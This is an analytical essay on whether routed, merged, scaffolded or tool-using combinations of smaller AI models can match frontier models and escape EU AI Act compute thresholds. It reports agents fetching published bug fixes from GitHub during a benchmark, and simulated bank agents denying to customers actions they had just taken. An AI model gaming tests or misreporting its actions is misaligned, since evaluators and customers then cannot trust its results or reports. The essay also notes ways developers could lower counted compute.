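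A checker's value is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, where telling models they were wrong nearly tripled the gain from trying again. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback. Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

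Extra computation helps more on cyberattack tasks. AISI measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had found that the length doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. Success on these tasks is unambiguous because the agent either captures a hidden piece of text or doesn't.

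The returns diminish, however. In earlier work on these tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the tokens.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. This makes it harder to lift a model from below a threshold to the frontier, because the frontier model can use the same methods and will probably gain more from them. However, older models are not necessarily smaller, and AISI did not test models chosen for low training compute.

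### Changing only the scaffold

Published comparisons disagree widely about how much a scaffold adds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of five models on GAIA, a test of general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points. But METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Opus 4.5, or between OpenAI's Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time.

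Much of the disagreement seems to come from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 27 points, or four tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) was designed to compare the effect of switching scaffolds with that of rerunning the same one. It tested seven models on real software bugs in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the last of which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest bugs, switching scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%. No scaffold was best overall. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue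 answers that hit a length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. The scaffold affected cost most, changing it by a factor of three to four for one model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the choice of scaffold made little difference. Across 642 tasks, three models and three scaffolds, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share may be small because the three models were close in strength.

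Early runs by Liu and Han show how easily a tool's contribution can be mistaken for a model's skill. The agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, they fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and removed the agents' internet access.

All of these studies compare working scaffolds with each other, and none tests a model without one. A model that can't open files or run tests could hardly fix a bug in a large program. So the first competent scaffold probably adds a great deal and later refinements add little, at least for strong models on coding. The choice of scaffold may also matter less in software repair than in most other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the ranking of models is under different scaffolds, where 1 means the same ranking. It found 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing scientific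 results but 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with wide uncertainty around both.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness made a large difference to one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

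| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The model did better with memory and no extra reasoning than without memory at maximum effort, and it cost less. OpenAI had already explained why in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

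OpenAI has an interest in the higher numbers, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect in its own runs. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removes that reasoning, so I would not read the effect as 37 points of new capability. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way.

Memory improved the older model, Sol, a lot, but the choice of model still mattered more. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports (including TNW's own) compared 99.9% for the newer model, Astra, with 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. With memory, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, where its Standard score had been higher.

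### Rule-following in a simulated bank

A scaffold can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four mid-size open-weight models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, with 156 cases based on rules such as the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan. Each model ran in five harnesses:

- a pipeline in which the bank's software did every lookup first and the model made one decision
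- a tool loop with the bank's manual in the instructions
- the same loop, with the manual available only through search
- the loop with a long customer history added
- the loop with a second copy of the model approving or blocking each action and message.

Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next ranged from 82.1% with search to 93.6% with the reviewer, enough to move it from last place among the four models to first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash varied by 1.9 points, a difference chance could easily explain. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so Huyut calls the pattern suggestive.

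The reviewer was the most useful addition. It cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. But with or without it, the models miscounted days under the loan-withdrawal rule and got about a third of cases wrong. The reviewer is a second copy of the model, so it presumably makes the same mistake. Huyut suggests using ordinary code for such rules, which would count the days correctly every time.

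In about a quarter of violations, the agent also denied to the customer what it had just done, for example by saying that the withdrawal period had expired when it had already processed the withdrawal. A checker that read only the conversation would have missed these violations. The bank and its customers are invented, the models ran with reasoning switched off, and some of the manual's rules are stricter than the law, so the rates may not apply to real banks.

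### How large a gap can this close?

Researchers have tried to express run-time gains as increases in training compute, which would allow direct comparison with the legal thresholds. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed techniques such as prompting, tools and scaffolds, and found that most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The models they covered are now several generations old, and developers have since built many of those techniques into training.

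*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on a request usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue further, and using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

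At these rates, one of the models in System A, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is not far from either threshold. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP has 2.5 times its training compute, and matching that model would take about 2.5 to 4 times the inference compute. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has 25 times its training compute, and matching that one would take about 25 to 125 times the inference compute. A frontier model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have 250 times its training compute, and so would be out of reach except in mathematics and coding.

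I would treat these figures as optimistic. They come from a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, and the supporting data that Pistillo and Villalobos show are for a code model that made many attempts and kept the best, so the figures assume there is a way to identify the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings and that the rates could differ by task. (Their illustration also counts a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.) The normal amount of run-time computation is also hard to determine. They put it at about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly the computation needed for a single token. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it may already have made much of the trade between training and run-time computation.

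Pistillo and Villalobos expect cost to deter developers, since the extra computation recurs with every request. That cost is a real obstacle for a mass-market product but hardly matters to a user with a few hard problems. If the System A model has 49 billion active parameters and makes 125 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, one request uses about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP. It would take some 800 million such requests to use up the computation saved by not training a model at 10^26 FLOP.

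A model below the threshold is therefore most likely to match a larger one on a small number of problems whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as speeding up a program, proving a formal theorem or finding a working attack on a computer system. It seems plausible that it could match a model trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute on these problems, if the larger model uses its ordinary amount of run-time computation. If both models get the larger run-time budget, AISI's results suggest that much of the gap will remain. Extra attempts by the same model may barely narrow the gap for medical advice, or for a rule that the model consistently misapplies.

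## What can a general model do with narrow specialist models and tools?

A specialist tool can give a model an ability it lacks altogether, such as predicting how a protein folds, whereas repeated attempts help only with problems the model can sometimes solve. System D, a general-purpose model that directs narrow scientific tools, may therefore perform much better than expected from its training compute. Published tests support this for single steps, such as a calculation or a database lookup. There is less evidence for long projects, because most successful agents use a frontier model to direct the tools.

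### Who does what in System D

Suppose a researcher asks System D for a washing-powder enzyme that keeps working in hot water. The general model interprets the request and chooses the steps. It searches a protein database for known enzymes, sends their sequences to a narrow model that predicts stability at high temperatures, and runs a short program to rank the results. It then checks the ranking for obvious errors and writes a recommendation. The general model has to choose the right tools and interpret their outputs, but it doesn't have to be able to predict stability itself.

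*AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of these systems, points out that only external components, such as documents, tools or a connected specialist model, can extend what an agent draws on. Connecting these components has become easy. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard from late 2024 for linking tools to language models, a developer wraps a database, program or specialist model once, and any compatible agent can use it.

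Developers can also use a specialist model to train the general one. In one method, the biological model scores the general model's answers during fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and the general model learns to give answers that score well, but also learns the specialist's mistakes. The general model can then run without the specialist, so a regulator would find only one model, whereas System D has several.

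### Training compute is a poor measure of narrow tools

Evo 2 is a family of biological models that predict and generate DNA sequences, much as language models do with text. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* gives the figures needed to estimate its training compute. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The smaller has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion. Each nucleotide is one token, so the 6 × P × D formula gives

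larger version: 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

smaller version: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

These estimates are rough, partly because the formula ignores the extra work of processing very long sequences. The larger version used more than half the training compute of a System A model, and about 22 times the 10^23 FLOP in the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose model. But it generates DNA, not language, so it falls outside that category. A conventional program, such as one that compares two DNA sequences, has no training compute, so no compute threshold can cover it.

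Some useful combinations don't include a general-purpose model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a search in which separate predictive models guided Evo 2 towards DNA with a chosen pattern of accessibility in cells, and experiments confirmed the pattern. Evo 2's parameters, code and training data are public, so any integrator can use it as a component.

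The US government briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe the training, their protection of the weights and the results of adversarial safety tests. Both thresholds were provisional until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. By the estimates above, the larger Evo 2 model is far over the biological threshold and the smaller one is almost exactly at it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct under *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

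Setting the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for biological models made sense, since a narrow model can be very capable in its field with relatively little compute. But the order's thresholds applied to each model separately. A company could have connected two biological models, each trained with 6 × 10^22 operations, to a language model trained with 10^25 without having to report any of them. A model trained mostly on text with some DNA would have faced only the higher threshold. More generally, models that each seem safe when tested alone can be misused in combination.

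### Science agents with and without tools

The first science agents showed that a language model could direct specialist tools, but not how much each part contributed. *ChemCrow* (2023) connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including literature search and software for analysing molecules and reactions, and evaluated the combined system on 14 chemistry use cases. In the same year, Boiko and colleagues built the system now known as Coscientist. Its several language models used web search, documents and code to plan and carry out chemistry experiments, according to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023). Both systems relied on GPT-4, the frontier model of the time, so neither is a historical example of System D.

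*Biomni* presents a biomedical agent from 2025 that can use 150 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. On questions that require searching biological databases, it scored 74.4%, against 40.8% for a general coding agent and 74.7% for human experts. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored 81.9%, against 78.8% for humans. Biomni's developers had refined its tools on 45 questions from the same benchmark before testing it on 315 others, which probably helped. The coding agent also differed from Biomni in more than its tools, so the 34-point gap can't be attributed to tools alone.

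*ToolUniverse* (2025) avoided that second problem by running the same agent and base model with and without its collection of scientific tools, once in Claude Code and once in Codex. The tools substantially improved accuracy. The equipped agents also beat Biomni on Biomni's own test items, so a general agent with good tools can outperform one built for biology. However, Claude Code and Codex normally run their makers' strongest models, and a weaker model might benefit less from the same tools.

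The results for smaller general models depend on how much planning the task requires. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than 50 times as many parameters, on four molecular tasks. Without tools, both made extreme errors when predicting numbers. Overall, they performed about equally well, with each ahead on two tasks. Four tasks are few, but the result is consistent with the tools doing the difficult part. Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula, well below the 10^25 threshold.

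A small model can also learn to call tools accurately. *BioTool* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,040 human-checked examples covering 124 biomedical tools. The model then wrote better tool calls than leading proprietary models. Each example needs only one call, though, so the result doesn't show that the small model could plan a project.

On harder questions, open models have done badly even with good tools. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested two of them with Biomni's tools on 12 open-ended questions about data from individual cells. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 2.15 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 1.92. In both cases, a separate component selected suitable tools before the planning started. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's average fell to 1.56 and Qwen's fell to 1.80, though Qwen's smaller drop may be noise. At least for GPT-OSS-120B, choosing among many tools seems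 to be a large part of the difficulty.

*AI for Biologists* describes more ambitious systems, such as the Virtual Lab, in which language models play a principal investigator and a team of specialists. The Virtual Lab designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments). A successful design shows that the whole system can work, but a developer would need to swap in a smaller general model to learn whether the frontier model was necessary. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* calls a general reasoning layer over specialist models a "design hypothesis rather than a demonstrated optimum" and recommends testing it against matched specialist systems.

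### Novices in a real laboratory

Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to performance in physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model a virology workflow.

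In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group (P = 0.759). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and at the actual rates they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On one core task, cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks after the fact estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

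The trial did not test System D, because participants used general chat models with no agent to run specialist tools for them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate what happens once developers add scaffolding and tools, and mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. Better analysis still wouldn't give a novice hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it shows people what to do.

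The results for computer-based work are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. On most of the benchmarks, the best model did even better alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, it scored 60.5%, while assisted novices averaged 42.2%. An agent that uses the tools itself could avoid some of this loss of accuracy, but only in the part of a project done on a computer.

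### Did small models find the Mythos flaws?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISLE, a company with a rival system for finding and fixing flaws, replied that small open models could do much of the same analysis. If so, cheap models inside good software could replace a frontier model for this work. But finding a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it in an operating system, so the strength of AISLE's evidence depends on how much code its models had to search.

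For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's first report, Fort isolated the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. He asked eight models to assess the function and told them where its input came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested the corrected function, and most of the models reported a flaw there too. Only GPT-OSS-120B assessed both versions correctly in every run. Fort acknowledges that the tests gave the models the relevant code, often with hints, and that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

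Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, came closer to a real search. It describes a simple scanner that examines each file separately. One model call summarises the file, another looks for flaws, and several more try to reject false findings. Fort first ran the scanner with six models on the file already known to contain the FreeBSD flaw. He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, this time using only GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some new bugs. The model calls cost under $100 in total.

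A cheap model can therefore find real bugs across a whole codebase, if someone checks its output. But Fort does not report scanning the whole kernel with an open-weight model, and the bugs he found in the kernel did not include the one credited to Mythos.

Other studies tested the same FreeBSD flaw. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another company that sells code scanning, used a plain prompt. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave models read-only tools and used a second model call to check each finding, but gave no hints about the flaw. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, reran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models.

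| Test | Code supplied | Open models that found the flaw | Closed models that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single prompt | One function, with context | All of those tested | All of those tested |
| Semgrep | One function | Qwen 3.6-plus, 7 of 8 runs | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 of 8 each |
| Fort, scanner | One file | GPT-OSS-120B, 3 of 3; GPT-OSS-20B, 2 of 3; Qwen3-32B, 1 of 3 | GPT-5.4, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4-mini and nano, 2 of 3 each |
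| Semgrep | One file | None as the main finding | GPT-5.4, 2 of 8 as the main finding |
| David and Gervais | Two files | Kimi K2, 0 of 3 | GPT-5.5, 3 of 3 |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Found on a rerun, among many false findings | Not tested |

Kimi K2 found the flaw whenever Fort showed it the right function, but it found none of six flaws linked to Mythos when David and Gervais gave it the files. It submitted 21 candidates in 18 attempts, while GPT-5.5 matched the target five times. But Kimi K2's attempts cost $3.50 in total and GPT-5.5's cost $60.87, so Kimi K2 could have made about 17 times as many attempts for the same money. David and Gervais did not test this. Their third model found one target. They label it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give seems to belong to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so this result is weak evidence about recent Claude models.

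Fort's scanner did better on a whole file than Semgrep's plain prompt, probably because of the extra steps around the model. Fort also built it after Anthropic had published the flaw, with prompts tuned to memory errors, which include this flaw. Semgrep found that models did better when a conventional program first picked out suspicious code, as in System D.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers stronger evidence that open components can find new software flaws without a closed model. Its pipeline combined fine-tuned open-weight models with conventional program analysis and found five previously unreported flaws. It did much worse when general-purpose models replaced the fine-tuned ones. The pipeline covers only memory errors in two programming languages.

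False findings remain a weakness of small models because somebody has to check them. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. More than 21,000 others had no outside review. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that an open-weight model beat Mythos on one type of web flaw: its findings were more accurate and it found a larger share of the flaws. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once.

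Most of these comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. AISLE now advertises that its multi-model system matched Mythos in FreeBSD discoveries that April, and Anthropic benefits if its model seems exceptional. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* adds little to the case for small models because it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both frontier models.

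Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more independent and separates finding a flaw from building a working attack on it. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the surge of discoveries after Mythos may partly reflect higher spending. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend in building attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports a similar gap on ExploitBench, which tests attack building: 57.2 for Mythos, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. These scores are for individual models, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether specialist tools would let a smaller model close the gap.

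## When does a combination count as a regulated model under the EU AI Act?

The EU's duties for systemic-risk models apply to a combination of models only if the combination is itself legally a model, however well it performs. Merging four models into one set of weights produces a single model, and the compute used to train all four counts towards its total. Putting a router in front of the same four models almost certainly leaves four separate models, and the EU seems to have published no rule for adding their compute together.

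### The definition and the 10^23 criterion

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can perform a wide range of tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the model is released, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

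Developers can't measure "significant generality", so the European Commission added a numerical test based on 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say it chose compute because compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and had no condition on outputs. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

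The definition prevails over the criterion, so an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model, while a narrow one above that threshold is not. Besides models for transcription, chess and weather, the Commission's examples of narrow models include one trained with 10^24 FLOP to write songs from text prompts. It meets the criterion because it exceeds the threshold and generates speech, in the form of sung lyrics, but it is not general-purpose if it can only make music. Models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of pictures are also excluded.

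The Commission applies this test to one model at a time. Ten narrow models could together cover a wide range of tasks, as the tools in System D might, but the guidelines have no step for assessing them as a group. System A's four models are easier to classify because each is a chat model with 40 times the indicative compute. All four are therefore general-purpose models, and their makers have the basic documentation and copyright duties.

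A company still has those duties if it offers its models only as part of a product. The Commission considers a model to be on the EU market if its maker offers it through a programming interface, builds it into a web chatbot, or uses it internally for processes essential to providing a service to others. A firm that trained all four of System A's models and sold only the routed service would therefore be the provider of four general-purpose models.

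### Systemic risk above and below 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore to be a systemic-risk model. The provider must estimate the compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold.

The maker can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts based on how performance grows with scale. Safety measures don't help its case, because they reduce the danger from a model's capabilities without showing that the capabilities are absent. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission reads "most advanced" as relative to other models at the time, so the same capabilities may qualify one year and not the next.

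Below 10^25 FLOP, a maker need not notify anyone unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission can do so if it concludes that the model rivals the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

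Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. The Austrian regulator RTR lists the technical criteria as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission adds in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

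Of the model rules, the criterion on tools comes closest to addressing composite systems. It would presumably let the Commission designate one of System A's models based on what that model can do with search, code and a set of scientific programs. It is unclear whether another language model counts as a tool. If it does, a small orchestrator that directs stronger models might qualify because of the capabilities they add. But the Commission can designate only a model, so it couldn't designate the router and the four models as a unit. The new duties would also fall on the maker of the designated model, who may have no connection with the integrator.

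### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The main inclusions and exclusions are as follows.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
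| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded data | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger parent. Suppose that one trillion of the nearly 14 trillion tokens used to train one of System A's models came from a parent with 500 billion active parameters, which its maker had trained with 10^26 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the data took

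2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

If the data stays private, the smaller model's total rises from 4 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, still half the threshold. The 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent is not counted, although some of the parent's skill may well have passed to the smaller model. A combination of models below the threshold can therefore benefit indirectly from a good deal of frontier training.

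Counting discarded data can change the result. If the developer kept only one output in ten, generating all the outputs would have taken 10^25 FLOP and the total would be 1.4 × 10^25, which triggers the presumption. Making the training data public would apparently bring the total back to 4 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data, but the exclusion also gives developers an easy way to lower the count.

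### Models that meet only at run time

These rules cover combining models only by combining their weights. They do not address models that stay separate and exchange only inputs and outputs while a product runs. The Act's wording also suggests that such models should not be counted together. Recital 111, an explanatory note in the Act's preamble, refers to computation meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment", whereas a router runs after deployment.

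The European Commission's FAQ comes closest to addressing combinations of models in its answer on AI agents. The Commission notes that some people use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, and it considers the existing definitions of a system and a general-purpose model enough to cover agents. In practice, this seems to mean that system rules apply to the whole and model rules apply to each model inside it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

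An assembled product that can serve many purposes is a "general-purpose AI system" under the Act. This is a different category from a general-purpose AI model, and the 10^25 presumption applies only to models. The Act's other duties for the assembled system depend largely on what it is for.

### Systems A and B compared

System B, the merged version, has a counted total of

4 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

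Even with the 30% margin for error, the figure would be at least 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. In System A, each model stays at 4 × 10^24, so the presumption doesn't apply to any of them.

B's maker would have a reasonable chance of rebutting the presumption. Averaging four models of the same size gives a model of that size, and there is little reason to expect it to perform like one trained from the start with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and B exceeds it by only 60%. The counting rule could therefore bring B into the regime and the Commission could then release it, while A might perform better and never come under review.

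These totals assume that the four models were trained from scratch. Merging usually works best with models that share a base, which complicates the count. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a single model, even if they are sold under new names. It takes this broad view because developers change their models constantly and nobody has a good test for when a changed model becomes a new one.

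Suppose one company trains a base with b FLOP and then develops four specialists from it, each with 4 × 10^24 FLOP behind it in total. Counting the base once, the compute behind all four is

b + 4 × (4 × 10^24 − b) = 1.6 × 10^25 − 3b

This total exceeds 10^25 FLOP if the base took less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half the compute behind each specialist. A router over all four could trigger the presumption, although no version would do so alone, if the four are legally one model and the compute of parallel versions adds up. The guidelines don't settle whether it does. The company would argue that no version benefited from the others' training, and the Commission could reply that its rule covers all development after the pre-training run.

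| Arrangement | Models in law | Counted compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, four unrelated models | Four | 4 × 10^24 each | No |
| B, four unrelated models merged | One | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A, one company, base of 3.6 × 10^24 | Probably one | 5.2 × 10^24 if versions add up | No |
| A, one company, base of 10^24 | Probably one | 1.3 × 10^25 if versions add up | Possibly |
| B, merged from a base of 3.6 × 10^24 | One | 5.2 × 10^24 if the base counts once | Probably not |

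In the last row, counting the base separately for each specialist would give 1.6 × 10^25 again. Counting it once fits the general rule better, because the developer performed that computation only once.

### Could a trained router turn four models into one?

Whether a combination counts as a regulated model probably depends on what the training changes. If a developer trains a router to choose among four models, using records of which one answered best, the four models keep their weights and still work alone. By the tests that Sun et al. and Schiestle and Imbrie propose, this remains a system of several models. The router is a small extra model that only outputs a choice, so it wouldn't be a general-purpose model unless the developer used a language model as the router.

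A developer with access to the weights could go further, train the router and all four models together, and release the result as one package. This looks much more like a single mixture-of-experts model. Schiestle and Imbrie would count it as one because the router and experts were trained together. The Commission's rule on weights used as a starting point would then also count the compute used to train all four earlier, for a total of more than 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Sun and colleagues' test is harder to apply, since each of the four models could still answer a question alone.

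The guidelines give no example of either design. Their notion of a "model" is deliberately broad, which might help a regulator who wanted to treat a tightly coupled set as one model. But the Commission defines a model's lifecycle as starting with one large pre-training run, and four unrelated models come from four such runs. An integrator that rents models through APIs can't train them jointly in this way, so the question won't arise for most routed products.

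### When a modifier becomes a provider

An integrator may fine-tune one of the models before connecting it to the others. Whether the integrator then becomes the provider of the modified model depends mainly on whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. For one of System A's models, a third is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The European Commission expects only exceptional cases to meet the test.

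If the integrator doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, fallback values apply:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The fallbacks, which apply when the integrator doesn't know a model's training compute, can be much stricter than the main test. The limit falls to a fortieth of its normal value for a System A model, and to a tenth for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. An integrator planning heavy fine-tuning therefore has good reason to ask the model's maker for its training compute.

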